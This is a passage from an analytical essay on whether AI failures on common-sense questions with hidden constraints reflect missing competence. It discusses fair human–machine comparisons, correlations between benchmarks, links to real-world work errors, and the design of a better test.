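Even on a fair sample of questions, a failure might come from the way the test works rather than a missing ability. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives examples of this from psychology. Babies know something about falling objects, since they stare for longer, as if surprised, when researchers show them an object that seems to float without support. They still drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

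Removing an obstacle can also help show that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made it more likely that he lacked the capacity for grammar as well as speech.

Firestone recommends three ways to compare people and machines more fairly: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each. Image-recognition programs that had to pick labels from a fixed list had identified meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. When people in one study also had to choose from labels on that list, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

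Other differences remained under fair conditions. Several image-recognition networks couldn't learn to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million.

A fair comparison on the car wash question would give people and models the same wording and options, and ask both to explain their choice. Wunderlich asked only the models to explain. CORE-100 requires models to give their choice first, which may also have held some of them back. Ying and colleagues cite work by Hu and Frank showing that such extra demands can hide what a model can do.

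This defence has a limit, because noticing unstated facts is part of common sense, whereas a baby's control of its hands has nothing to do with knowing that things fall. Models rarely failed on CORE-100 when the question stated the hidden constraint, so they could use the fact. But a model that needs the reminder may have the knowledge and still lack some of the competence that the question tests.

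Comparisons can also be unfair because they score machines against an inflated idea of human competence. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this "anthropofabulation". Tang's untested assumption that "any child could answer" his questions may be an example.

### Do scores on easy questions add information?

A test of easy questions is less useful if other benchmarks already predict its results. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* found a median correlation of 0.73 between different benchmarks' rankings of the same models, where 1 means identical rankings. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* puts the median at 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for those in different fields, such as mathematics and coding.

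These figures are high partly because they cover both old and new models. A model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test, which makes the rankings agree even if the tests measure different abilities. Correlations among models released at about the same time could be much lower.

Epoch AI's statistical analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found one main component that accounts for about half the variation in scores. SimpleBench has a weight of 0.27 in that component, close to the 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a test of expert science. A model that does well on difficult science questions will therefore tend to do well on SimpleBench too.

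Scores on different benchmarks may rise together because models have a single underlying ability that improves them all, or because developers are working on many separate abilities at the same time. If there is a single ability, mistakes on easy questions should become rarer as models improve in general. If the abilities are separate, developers may have to train models specifically to avoid these mistakes. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for separate abilities in a second, smaller pattern in benchmark scores, in which Claude models do well at computer tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics.

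Agreement about which model is best also doesn't show how models compare with people. If every model scored 30 points lower on questions with hidden constraints, the rankings would stay the same. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) therefore added human scores to the data. Most people do almost perfectly on certain abstract puzzles and close to chance on expert science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single scale can fit both people and models.

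The revised index has four scales and predicts missing scores much better than a single scale does. It places the best models of August 2026 above the average person on abstract puzzles but below experts. But it has scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, and four of its ten runs put the human groups in different places. *ADELE technical blog* notes that other analyses have found one, two or three abilities, depending on which models and benchmarks they included.

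Results on CORE-100 give some evidence that questions with hidden constraints add information beyond general capability. *A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks*, a 2026 LessWrong post, names GPT-5.4 as one of the three best models of the time. On CORE-100, GPT-5.4 came ninth out of ten, well behind the older DeepSeek R1. General capability would not have predicted that order, although this is only one pair of models.

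### Do these failures predict mistakes in real work?

The evidence on real work is indirect. *A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks* groups benchmarks by how similarly models perform on them. It puts SimpleBench in a different group from GDPval, which tests economically useful tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software problems. The four-scale index also puts abstract puzzles on a different scale from the Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance projects.

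This suggests that a score on questions people find easy is a poor substitute for a score on work tasks. But SimpleBench's group also contains a test of long software tasks, and the post calls that group the "leftovers". Many pairs of benchmarks had only a few models in common, so the groups could change with more data.

Neither analysis covers individual mistakes. A model could fail at work by missing unstated requirements even if its SimpleBench score doesn't predict its overall work score. To test this, researchers could collect errors from real projects, mark those where the model missed an unstated requirement, and check whether models with low selectivity make more of them. They would also need to compare models of similar general capability, since weaker models probably make more errors of every kind.

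### A test that would support the inference

A better test would start with a narrower claim, for example, that a model gives sound advice about everyday errands. The testers could then draw a random sample of the questions people really ask. They would need about 9,500 questions to measure an error rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points.

An easier method is to measure separately how often questions have a hidden constraint and how often a model gets those questions wrong. People would first mark which questions in a large random sample have a hidden constraint. They would need to do this only once, since the results could be reused for every later model. Testers would then examine each model closely on questions with constraints. If 1% of questions have one and a model misses 60% of them, it gets 0.6% of all questions wrong for that reason.

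The test would also need several other features:

- **Other routes to the answer.** The questions would be unpublished, and each would have a version with the constraint removed, so that neither memory nor caution could produce a high score.
- **Similar situations.** Some questions would involve kinds of constraint that appear in no published test. If a model did about as well on these as on familiar ones, testers could measure how far its success carries over instead of assuming that it does.
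- **Human scores.** People who had no part in selecting the questions would answer them under the same conditions as the models. The results would show how much individuals vary as well as the average.
- **Occasional and consistent errors.** Each model would answer every question many times, so that testers could tell the two apart.
- **Prediction.** Testers would state in advance which mistakes a low score should predict in real use, and then check.

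CORE-100 and Humanity's First Exam each have some of these features. But people wrote or selected the questions for both, so neither can show how often a model's advice fails in ordinary use.
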